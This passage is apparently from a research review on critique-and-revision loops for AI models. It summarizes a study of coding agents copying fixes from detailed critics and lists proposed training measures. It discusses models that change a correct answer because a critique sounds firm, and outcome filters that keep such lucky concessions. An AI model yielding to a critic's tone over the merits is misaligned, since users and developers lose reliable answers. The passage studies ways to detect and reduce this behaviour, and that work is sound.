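What a revision can teach also depends on how much of the solution the critic provides. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) paired coding agents with a critic that commented every five or ten steps. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic, they compared detailed critiques, which could include code and commands, with high-level ones that named the problem and suggested a direction. The agents' weights did not change.

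In 23 of 50 tasks with detailed critiques, the agent copied more than 30% of the lines in its final patch from the critic, compared with one task with high-level critiques. Copying often worked, since the agent solved 32 tasks with detailed critiques and 22 with high-level ones. The agent tended to copy the fix and succeed when the critic dictated only one, but tended to pick a wrong fix when the critic offered several without choosing. This difference could come from the critic's firmness, but also from the fact that a single correct fix contains more information than a list of possibilities.

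Detailed critiques had an advantage only when the critic was strong. When Gandhi and colleagues trained an 8B critic on each kind of critique, the high-level version did slightly better with both agents they tested. One agent solved 13.8% of 500 tasks with the high-level critic and 12.6% with the detailed one, and the other solved 25.2% and 24.6%. These differences of six and three tasks could be chance. Brief feedback also beat detailed feedback in the earlier translation experiment. None of these comparisons varied tone on the coding tasks.

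If developers trained an agent on its successful runs with a detailed critic, filtering by outcome would keep many patches that the agent had mostly copied from the critic. The agent might learn useful code from them, but it would get little practice in deciding whether a criticism is right.

### Practical measures

Some changes to critique loops have direct experimental support. Those marked as inferences follow from the evidence but have not been tested.

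1. Include mistaken critiques in the training data, and reward the model for keeping its answer when it receives them. Balanced persuasion training supports this. Mistaken critiques should probably be as detailed as valid ones, so that the model can't learn to trust every objection that comes with a reason (inference).

2. Where answers are checkable, reward corrections and penalise false flips separately. The ReCrit results support this, provided that developers also watch the accuracy of first answers.

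3. Train critics to tell right answers from wrong ones, and check their objections before the reviser reads them. *Critique-RL* supports the training, and the filter that Mei and colleagues built for coding agents supports the check.

4. Vary tone and authority labels independently of correctness (inference). Each valid or mistaken critique could appear in both a firm and a tentative version, with the same verdict and reasons. Firmness would then predict nothing about whether the critic is right. The drawback is that the model might also learn to ignore the tone of critics whose confidence is well calibrated.

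5. Before training on a correction, repeat the revision with the critique in a different tone (inference). If the model corrects its answer after the firm version but usually not after a tentative version with the same reasons, it may have yielded to the tone. This could catch some of the lucky concessions that an outcome filter misses, at the cost of extra revisions.

6. Have critics identify faults without writing the replacement when the aim is to improve the reviser's own judgement (inference). A strong critic's detailed fixes may be better when the aim is only to finish the task.

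7. Measure false flips and corrections before and after training, using new critiques in several tones (inference). The results for ReCrit's full system show why accuracy alone is not enough.
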